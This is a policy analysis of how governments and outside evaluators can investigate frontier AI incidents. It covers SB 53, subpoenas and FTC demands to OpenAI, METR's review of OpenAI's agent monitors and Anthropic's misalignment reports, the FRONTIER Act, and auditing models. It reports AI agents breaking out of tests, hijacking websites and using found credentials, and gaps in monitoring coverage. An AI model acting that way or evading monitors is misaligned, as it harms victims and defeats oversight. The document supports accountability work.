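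In California, an incident report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster lists the same four items for New York. Members of the public may also file reports in both states, though California's office has to review only those from developers. SB 53 gives that office no new power to ask follow-up questions. New York's new office could require more detail through its regulations.

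The White House has also announced a reporting requirement. In October President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force co-chaired by the head of the FTC, declared an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately and remedy them, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The United States has no comprehensive AI statute, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the mandate.

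### Employees and victims

An employee can reveal an incident that the developer chose not to report. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them from disclosing information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, and may not punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

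These conditions exclude many people. An engineer who builds test environments but has no responsibility for safety incidents would probably not qualify, and neither would a contractor, on a natural reading of "employee". The list of recipients doesn't include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though the Office receives the companies' own reports.

California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the law. SB 53 mainly adds protection for warnings about dangers that may be legal, but those dangers have to be enormous. Suppose an engineer had watched colleagues decide on 27 June that the alarm was no reason to stop the test. To use the new protection, the engineer would have needed grounds to think either that the decision broke OpenAI's framework or that it created a catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

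Employees who qualify get strong protection. An employee who sues over retaliation need only show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share reports made through the channel with officers and directors every quarter, but need not show a report to anyone the employee has accused.

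Victims can provide evidence without inside knowledge of the developer, and the developer cannot edit their records. KQED reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 automated actions from its own systems. But a victim's logs cover only its own network. Hugging Face could not have learned from its logs that OpenAI had switched off safeguards, or that OpenAI staff had seen warnings in May.

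### State subpoenas

An investigative subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI in October 2026. It was part of an inquiry that began with the Hugging Face incident and had grown to cover cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models generally. Bonta announced the subpoena's subject but not its list of demands, and he invited anyone with information to come forward.

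In California the process works like this:

1. The attorney general opens an investigation into a subject within his jurisdiction. He need not have started a formal hearing, as the California Supreme Court held in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961).
2. He issues a subpoena for testimony, papers or other items, and may also put written questions.
3. If the company refuses, he can petition a superior court under California Government Code section 11187. In a court filing of its own, the office of the California Attorney General called this the "sole mechanism" for compelling compliance.
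4. The judge checks that the subpoena was "regularly issued", meaning that its subject, its demands and the way the office served it comply with the code. If so, the judge must order the company to comply.
5. If the company disobeys that order, the court treats it as contempt, under section 11188 of the California Government Code.

A company can at first refuse a subpoena without penalty and gain time while the attorney general goes to court. It cannot defeat the subpoena by arguing that the state has no proof of a breach, because the judge does not require any. This matters under SB 53 because the attorney general may start with only a suspicion.

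Alabama's subpoena is public, so it gives a better idea of what such a demand contains. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) sets out 16 requests. OpenAI had to name everyone involved in the intrusion or the testing that led to it, describe its safety measures, and hand over everything about how it discovered the attack. It also had to produce documents on any other incident in which its models broke into a system or used credentials they found online. If a document no longer existed, OpenAI had to say who had destroyed it, when and why. Whoever compiled the response had to include an affidavit of compliance.

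OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review and would share a technical report with the relevant authorities, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That report was valuable, but OpenAI decided what went into it. The subpoena covers drafts and internal messages. It also covers what managers knew, which Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine.

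Alabama's Request 8 could do some damage. It requires OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that the request has no date limit. Investigators have good reason to want the names, because these people know where to look. But the request makes OpenAI compile a list of its internal critics, and Alabama made it less than three weeks after its attorney general joined the letter demanding that OpenAI protect whistleblowers. Investigators could reach many of the same witnesses by asking for the complaints with the names removed and inviting the people who made them to come forward.

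The subpoena also shows that routine consumer protection procedures are poorly suited to this kind of evidence. Its standard instructions call for electronic documents as single-page images, at most 1,000 to a folder, with searchable text alongside. That format works for emails, but it makes the traffic on the agents' message board awkward to study, and nobody can rerun a test from page images. OpenAI and the state could agree on another format, but somebody in the attorney general's office has to know what to ask for. Bonta was already building an AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Few other states have as many companies to watch or as much money for specialists.

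### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC can investigate nationwide. On 30 September it confirmed that it was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to Curi, and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

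The request for marketing materials fits the law the FTC enforces. To prove deception, the FTC has to compare what a company told the public with what the company was doing, so it needs documents showing both.

The FTC then demanded on 26 October that Anthropic executives testify, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day. It has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, so a demand for evidence can hurt a company well before anyone finds a breach.

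Refusing an FTC demand has much the same consequences as refusal in California. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil investigative demands*, a company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company doesn't comply, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to enforce the demand, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it then disobeys the court.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An evaluator's notes could give the FTC evidence that the developer did not write. But developers may let evaluators see less if they expect the notes to reach the government.

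### Technical skill without compulsory powers

Some public bodies have technical expertise but depend on agreements with developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, employs specialists who test advanced models for dangerous abilities and try to defeat their safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does similar work. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American centre's predecessor in August 2024.

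Given access, testing institutes can run a model again under different conditions and see whether a safeguard works, which a lawyer reviewing documents cannot do. But the results describe the model on the day of the test, and a breach usually depends on what people did months earlier. An institute that wanted to know why OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July could ask the company but could not compel an answer. The developer can also decide which model to hand over and for how long, and the institute cannot go to court if the developer refuses.

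A partnership with an enforcer would fill some of the gap. The attorney general could demand the logs and the institute could interpret them, if confidentiality law allowed the two to share information. Arnold and Llerena recommend the British institute to American policymakers as a source of trusted expertise. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress from California, would go further and create a federal AI safety institute with power to regulate how companies train their models. The European Union has already given both abilities to one body, the European Commission, which can request information from developers and evaluate their models.

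### Reporting without investigators

Arnold and Llerena argue that a duty to report achieves little without powers to investigate. The developer decides whether an incident qualifies, and officials cannot check that judgement from a short report. If no report arrives, the state cannot tell whether there was no incident or the developer failed to report one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

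The 2026 incidents seem at first to count against this argument, because the companies disclosed them without a subpoena. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed break-outs that had not triggered California's law. In September OpenAI also revealed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites, though it said they had reached only public information.

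But when OpenAI announced its part in the July attack, Hugging Face had already published its own account and the FBI knew of the intrusion, so keeping quiet would have been risky. An incident that outsiders had not yet traced to the developer is a better test of whether it will disclose voluntarily. In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, according to a Reuters investigation that Mission Local describes. The public learned of it from the journalists in September.

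California's lawsuit suggests that official questioning can reveal much that a company has not disclosed voluntarily. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI told the state's investigators about roughly three times as many losses of control as it had made public. Some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have intended to publish them later.

The voluntary accounts also covered some subjects much better than others. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the public could not yet answer, such as how OpenAI had detected the breach and whether similar incidents had happened before. By the end of August, OpenAI and the outside researchers had answered many of them. It was still unclear what the company's managers knew and whether they should have stopped the tests. An investigator needs internal documents and sworn testimony to answer those questions.

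A serious objection is that companies will report fewer incidents if officials punish them for the ones they report. Arnold and Llerena accept part of this, writing that while reporting is voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Alabama's subpoena, for example, defines the July intrusion partly by reference to OpenAI's own blog post, and several of its requests take phrases from that post and seek all the information behind them. Lawyers who read it are likely to advise other companies to publish less about their incidents. Companies might also look less hard for incidents.

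Compulsory reporting would remove the advantage of silence only if companies that stayed silent expected to be caught, and catching them takes investigators. Confidentiality also encourages reporting a little. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which keeps them from competitors and journalists. But the Office of Emergency Services may share the reports with other state agencies, and the act does not protect a developer from being penalized for a breach that its own report reveals.

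The reply is therefore a better argument against heavy penalties for companies that report honestly than against powers to investigate. A legislature could reduce the penalty for a company that reports promptly, or give the investigation to a body that cannot punish, as governments do with air accidents. It could also punish concealment more severely than the incident. SB 53 instead sets the same maximum penalty for a developer that hides an incident and one that reports a breach of its own framework.

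## Paid auditors and licensed verifiers

Public bodies with the power to investigate a developer often lack staff who can read its agents' transcripts or judge whether a monitor works. Most people with these skills work for the developers or for a few small outside organisations. Private bodies have therefore begun to do some of the work a regulator would otherwise do. Their findings are not binding, but an enforcer may have no other informed opinion to start from.

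Outside evaluators can come to examine a developer in three ways. The developer can invite an evaluator and agree with it on what to examine. A legislature can require the developer to hire an auditor, much as listed companies must have their accounts audited. Or a government can license certain organisations as verifiers and require the developer to use one. In November 2026 outside evaluators still got access at the companies' discretion, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would add the other two arrangements.

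| | Invited evaluator | Auditor under the FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The developer | The developer | The developer, from those with a licence |
| What it examines | Whatever the two sides agree | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
| How often | When invited | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
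| What it can see | What the developer agrees to show | Everything reasonably necessary | Everything reasonably necessary |

### METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested the system that OpenAI used to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour. They wanted to know how much agent activity the system covered and whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the testers' unusually deep access. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

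METR found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. It estimated that the system covered only 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. When the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

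An estimate like 75% to 94% would give an enforcer strong evidence of a breach if the developer had promised to monitor all its internal agents. But the public has seen very little of the basis for the estimate. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the testers had no independent right to reveal that it had done so. A state attorney general could still subpoena the full report.

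METR's October review of Anthropic was a much smaller job. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report about its models, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the part about models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. The review relied solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

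Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on how it had trained the models to behave. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An enforcer checking whether the published report gave a fair picture would start with those examples.

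METR then got better terms. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff access much like its own employees'. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions. METR can object publicly to the redactions without revealing what they cover.

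Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. It is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish.

A METR report of 5 November shows how much an outsider can learn with deep access and how little of it may reach the public. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development by then. In August it said its models had not reached that point and invited METR to test the claim. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that by October it was improving its AI about twice as fast as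 a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Crossing a threshold can mean that a developer owes extra safeguards, so a finding of breach could depend on this question. Such a finding would need a firmer judgement than "plausible". Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. That reason is believable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, as METR acknowledged.

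### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with two more members from each party on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the escape as the kind of incident that should not be kept private, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

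The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers in tiers based on the computing power they use and, for the upper tiers, their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
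| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed IVO |

Counting spending as well as revenue covers well-funded companies that sell little. Such companies could escape the framework duty in California's SB 53, which applies only above $500 million in revenue. But the FRONTIER Act would let the government raise the computing threshold and never lower it, so a developer that learned to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power could avoid the law entirely.

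A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would write the rules and license the IVOs. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If those requirements were demanding, they would deal with a weakness of SB 53, which lets a company promise as little as it likes.

### Auditors check compliance, IVOs check adequacy

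The annual auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework, and describe and explain any material departures. An IVO would assess whether the framework, the company's governance and its monitoring were good enough. After an event like the July intrusion, an auditor would check whether OpenAI had promised to run monitors on hacking tests. An IVO could object to a test without monitors even if OpenAI had made no such promise.

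Under the IVO's unusual and demanding standard, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to weigh benefits such as new medicines or faster research against a small chance that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The company knows most about the benefits and has a strong incentive to overstate them. A very useful model could also pass with safeguards that would be unacceptable on a less useful one.

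To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan setting out its tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records, access to its systems and interviews with its staff, though it could impose reasonable security rules. If the developer materially restricted access, the IVO would have to disclose this in its report. METR's testers at OpenAI had no comparable right to reveal redactions.

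After an IVO report, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about any recommended corrections. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether those steps were enough. The developer would send that opinion to the Under Secretary, with a summary of the findings, within 30 days of receiving the report. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

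The text does not plainly require the developer to make the corrections. It penalises a developer that does not hire an IVO, withholds access, fails to submit a report or lies in one. A developer could meet all of those duties while honestly replying that it intended to do nothing. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which could close this gap, but the list of penalised violations does not clearly include breaking those rules.

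### The 72-hour referral and emergency orders

If an IVO determined that a model's safeguards fell short in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. The bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as such an incident, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July intrusion by 23 July, and perhaps to file an earlier report on the events of late May. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI could have argued that a quickly contained escape did not qualify.

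After a referral, the Secretary could restrict or suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time. The order lasts 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to request an expedited hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
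3. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

The Secretary's power over internal use could have mattered in July, when an unreleased model did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face. But the Secretary could act only against an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill's threshold for catastrophe is as high as SB 53's. The attack fell far below that threshold, so the Secretary would have needed evidence that the same agents might soon do something much worse.

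The same official would accuse the developer, hear its objections and issue the final order, although the Secretary could appoint a hearing officer. The court would not decide the facts afresh, and could overturn the order only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Giving up some fairness for speed is defensible in an emergency lasting weeks. The short time limits on each order reduce the harm if the Secretary is wrong.

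The Secretary would not have to act on a referral. The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A Secretary who ignored an IVO's warning could therefore leave the rest of the federal government with no lawful way to act on that risk. Because only very large developers would have IVOs, nobody would have a duty to refer a dangerous model at a smaller company.

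### Who sees the reports and who can sue

An IVO would send its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes before the government saw it. The US attorney general could ask for the full version. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

The annual audit would go to the developer first. Within 30 days the developer would publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and to any state attorneys general who had opted in to the system. It is unclear which version the Under Secretary would receive, because one provision refers to a redacted audit report and another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. If the second provision prevailed, the Under Secretary, who writes the rules, would know more about a breach than the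 attorneys general, who could sue over it.

Those lawyers are the US attorney general and the attorneys general of states that have opted in. They could seek court orders and civil penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. An IVO could refer violations of the verification rules to them, but the bill gives the annual auditor no such role.

A state would have to notify the US attorney general before suing, or at the same time if earlier notice was not feasible. If the federal government had already sued the company over the same violations, the state could not sue. If the federal government sued later, the state's case would pause and could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. These rules would prevent a company from facing dozens of overlapping cases. But a federal attorney general who wanted to be lenient with a developer could sue,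 suspend the states' cases and settle cheaply, provided the settlement counted as a binding decision on the merits.

### Preemption and its critics

The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. States could still enforce laws protecting children, rules on their own use of AI, and general laws such as those against deception.

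Supporters of the federal bill want developers to follow one set of rules. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor from California, contrasted the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". The concern has some basis, since New York and California already set different deadlines for reporting the same incident. The bill is also stronger than SB 53 in several ways. It requires audits, and it counts thefts of model weights and losses of control as incidents even when nobody gets hurt.

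The timing of preemption is harder to defend. It would apply from the day the bill became law, because that section has no later start date. Large developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors, and the duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on the work. California might therefore be unable to enforce its framework rules for many months while no federal ones applied. The bill also doesn't make preemption depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck down the reporting rules, for example as compelled speech, the states might still be barred from replacing them. The bill has no whistleblower protections of its own.

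Critics attacked preemption again in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had earlier disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework, objected that the draft seemed designed to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments. Both were criticizing Anthropic's draft, but the FRONTIER Act would also displace state law, and a federal law that does so has to be good enough, and enforced well enough, to make up for the state cases it rules out.

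Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The auditor's client

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to please that company. If it reports a serious breach, it may lose next year's contract, and other clients may hear about the report. An auditor known to be lenient may win business. An auditor can favor the company without taking a bribe or lying outright, by giving it the benefit of the doubt whenever the evidence is unclear.

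The FRONTIER Act addresses the crudest forms of this conflict. Neither the developer nor the annual auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the results. The developer could still replace an auditor that had criticised it. The bill also requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, which is hard to reconcile with an income that would come from a handful of AI companies. It leaves the detailed conflict rules to the Under Secretary and tasks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, with reporting every year on whether IVOs are independent.

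The risk of losing its licence gives an IVO some reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a model that the IVO had verified turned out not to have acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections. But a hidden weakness may not come to light for years, while the IVO regularly needs clients to renew their contracts. The bill also gives IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might agree to verify a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage, but immunity removes one of an auditor's usual reasons to be careful.

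Evaluators who take no fee still have a conflict of interest. Anthropic accepts that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it, but every invited evaluator depends on it for access. The unpaid researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident worried about whether developers would invite outsiders again. NDTV reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

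### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of how to fix this conflict comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, a state in western India, the regulator required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factory chose the auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years on an experiment with 473 factories. About half, picked at random, moved to a reformed system with these features:

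- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the factory could not reward a favourable report.
- Other technical teams went back to a random sample of factories soon afterwards and repeated the measurements. These visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks more closely earned more.

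Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (the soot and dust in smoke), when the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

In the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so replacing dishonest people with honest ones cannot explain the improvement. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the factories' emissions varied). The worst polluters, whom the regulator was most likely to punish, made most of the reductions.

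The factories were chosen at random, so this is strong evidence that the reforms as a whole worked. It is weaker evidence about the effect of each reform, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Central payment without back-checks, for example, might have achieved much less.

### Which reforms would suit AI

Central payment would be the easiest arrangement to carry over to AI. The government could charge developers a levy and pay the auditors itself. There is a precedent in the FRONTIER Act, which already charges large developers a registration fee. The cost would be trivial for companies that spend billions on AI. Setting the levy high enough to keep skilled people would matter more, since developers can outbid almost anyone for them.

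Random assignment works best with many firms and many auditors. If only about five developers need an IVO and only a few organisations can do the work, an IVO that loses a client in the draw may well get it back in a year or two, and knowing this might affect how both sides behave. The choice is narrower still because a group that can assess biological risk may know little about monitoring agents. Changing teams often would also waste the knowledge each team had built up. METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic for a single subject.

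Personal ties are another obstacle in such a small field. Mother Jones reported that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, is married to Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board. Rules for financial auditors would normally keep someone from auditing a company whose board includes their spouse, though the marriage is not evidence of bias in her work. A strict version of those rules could exclude a large share of the people qualified to audit AI developers. The government could still choose the auditor, with or without a lottery. That would take the choice away from the company, which is a large part of what random assignment achieved in Gujarat.

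Back-checks would suit any claim based on a measurement that a second team can repeat. For example, another group could recalculate what share of OpenAI's agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, as long as OpenAI kept the logs and a record of how the system was configured at the time. This condition matters because OpenAI was already expanding the system while METR and Redwood were testing it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. This is close to a back-check, but it would deter carelessness better if a fixed share of assessments were chosen at random to be checked this way.

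Back-checks could also make redactions less damaging. A second team with access to the redacted evidence could say publicly whether the first team's conclusion followed from it. Readers of METR's November report would then not have to rely on METR alone, and Anthropic could still withhold anything useful to competitors.

The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure the smoke emissions they misreported, and the law set a limit on them. The largest difference with AI is that an evaluator often has no comparable measurement. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" loss-of-control risk. Companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Developers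 report scores on tests of a model's behaviour, but training may have taught the model only to do well on the tests.

An honest evaluator can therefore be wrong, and a second honest evaluator using the same methods may be wrong in the same way. Paying for accuracy does not help when nobody knows the right answer. So the Gujarat reforms would suit the FRONTIER Act's annual audit better than an IVO's judgement that a model's benefits outweigh its risks, because the audit mainly checks whether a company did what it had promised. Cotra's argument is also a reason to publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other researchers can find mistakes in the methods.

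The factories in Gujarat also had reason to respond to accurate reports because the regulator could shut them down. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would face a comparable threat after an IVO reported that a model's safeguards were inadequate only if the danger was both imminent and catastrophic, or if the Under Secretary's rules made the corrections compulsory and a court was willing to enforce them.

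## Investigation boards that cannot punish

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, but it cannot fine an airline, ground an aircraft or order a manufacturer to redesign a part. Those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed a similar board for incidents involving AI.

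### How the NTSB works

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and moved it out in 1974. The department helped run and regulate the transport system, so an accident could expose the department's own mistakes. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* quotes Congress's view that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The board had 416 employees in September 2025, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*.

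A major investigation usually goes like this:

1. Investigators go to the site and take charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. They can subpoena documents and witnesses, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena.
2. The board invites organisations whose people or products were involved to join as parties. The airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union may each send technical staff, but not lawyers or insurers. The FAA takes part automatically.
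3. The parties help to gather and check the facts. They may propose conclusions, but the board's own staff do the analysis.
4. The board votes on the probable cause and issues recommendations.
5. Each recipient decides whether to follow them. The Secretary of Transportation has to reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, but need not comply.

The party system gives the board access to engineers who know how the machine works, but it also lets a company that may be at fault see the evidence against it early. The board has some power to discipline parties. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from one investigation because the company had discussed unpublished details with reporters.

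That investigation concerned an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. A panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737-9 soon after take-off because Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight its workers needed to follow the company's procedure for removing parts. It also named the FAA's ineffective enforcement as a contributing factor, a conclusion that would have been awkward for a board inside the FAA's parent department.

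Besides investigating accidents, the NTSB hears appeals from pilots and mechanics when the FAA suspends their licences or fines them. It received 284 aviation licence cases in 2025. Its administrative law judges hear these cases first, and the board members hear any further appeal. The members who vote on the cause of a crash may therefore also decide whether a pilot's punishment stands.

Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the NTSB has closed. That is high for a body that cannot compel anyone, but it leaves out recommendations that are still open, which may include the most expensive ones. Since 2008 the NTSB has recommended equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). The equipment was still not compulsory in January 2025, when an Army helicopter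 and an airliner collided near Washington. A year later the NTSB (2026) told lawmakers that a House bill written in response would leave many of its recommendations unmet. Lawmakers revised the bill in March with the board's help, but in late July the NTSB published another statement from its chairwoman about recommendations that remained open.

### What crash victims can use in court

The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. Without this rule, companies would have reason to fight over the probable cause as they would at trial.

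Victims can still use much of the evidence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) distinguishes the board's accident report, which contains the probable cause and is barred as evidence, from the investigators' factual report. Lawyers sometimes try to bring in the barred report through an expert witness. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the judge threw out both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. Crash victims therefore get many of the facts from the board but have to prove fault with their own experts.

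### Confidential reports and immunity

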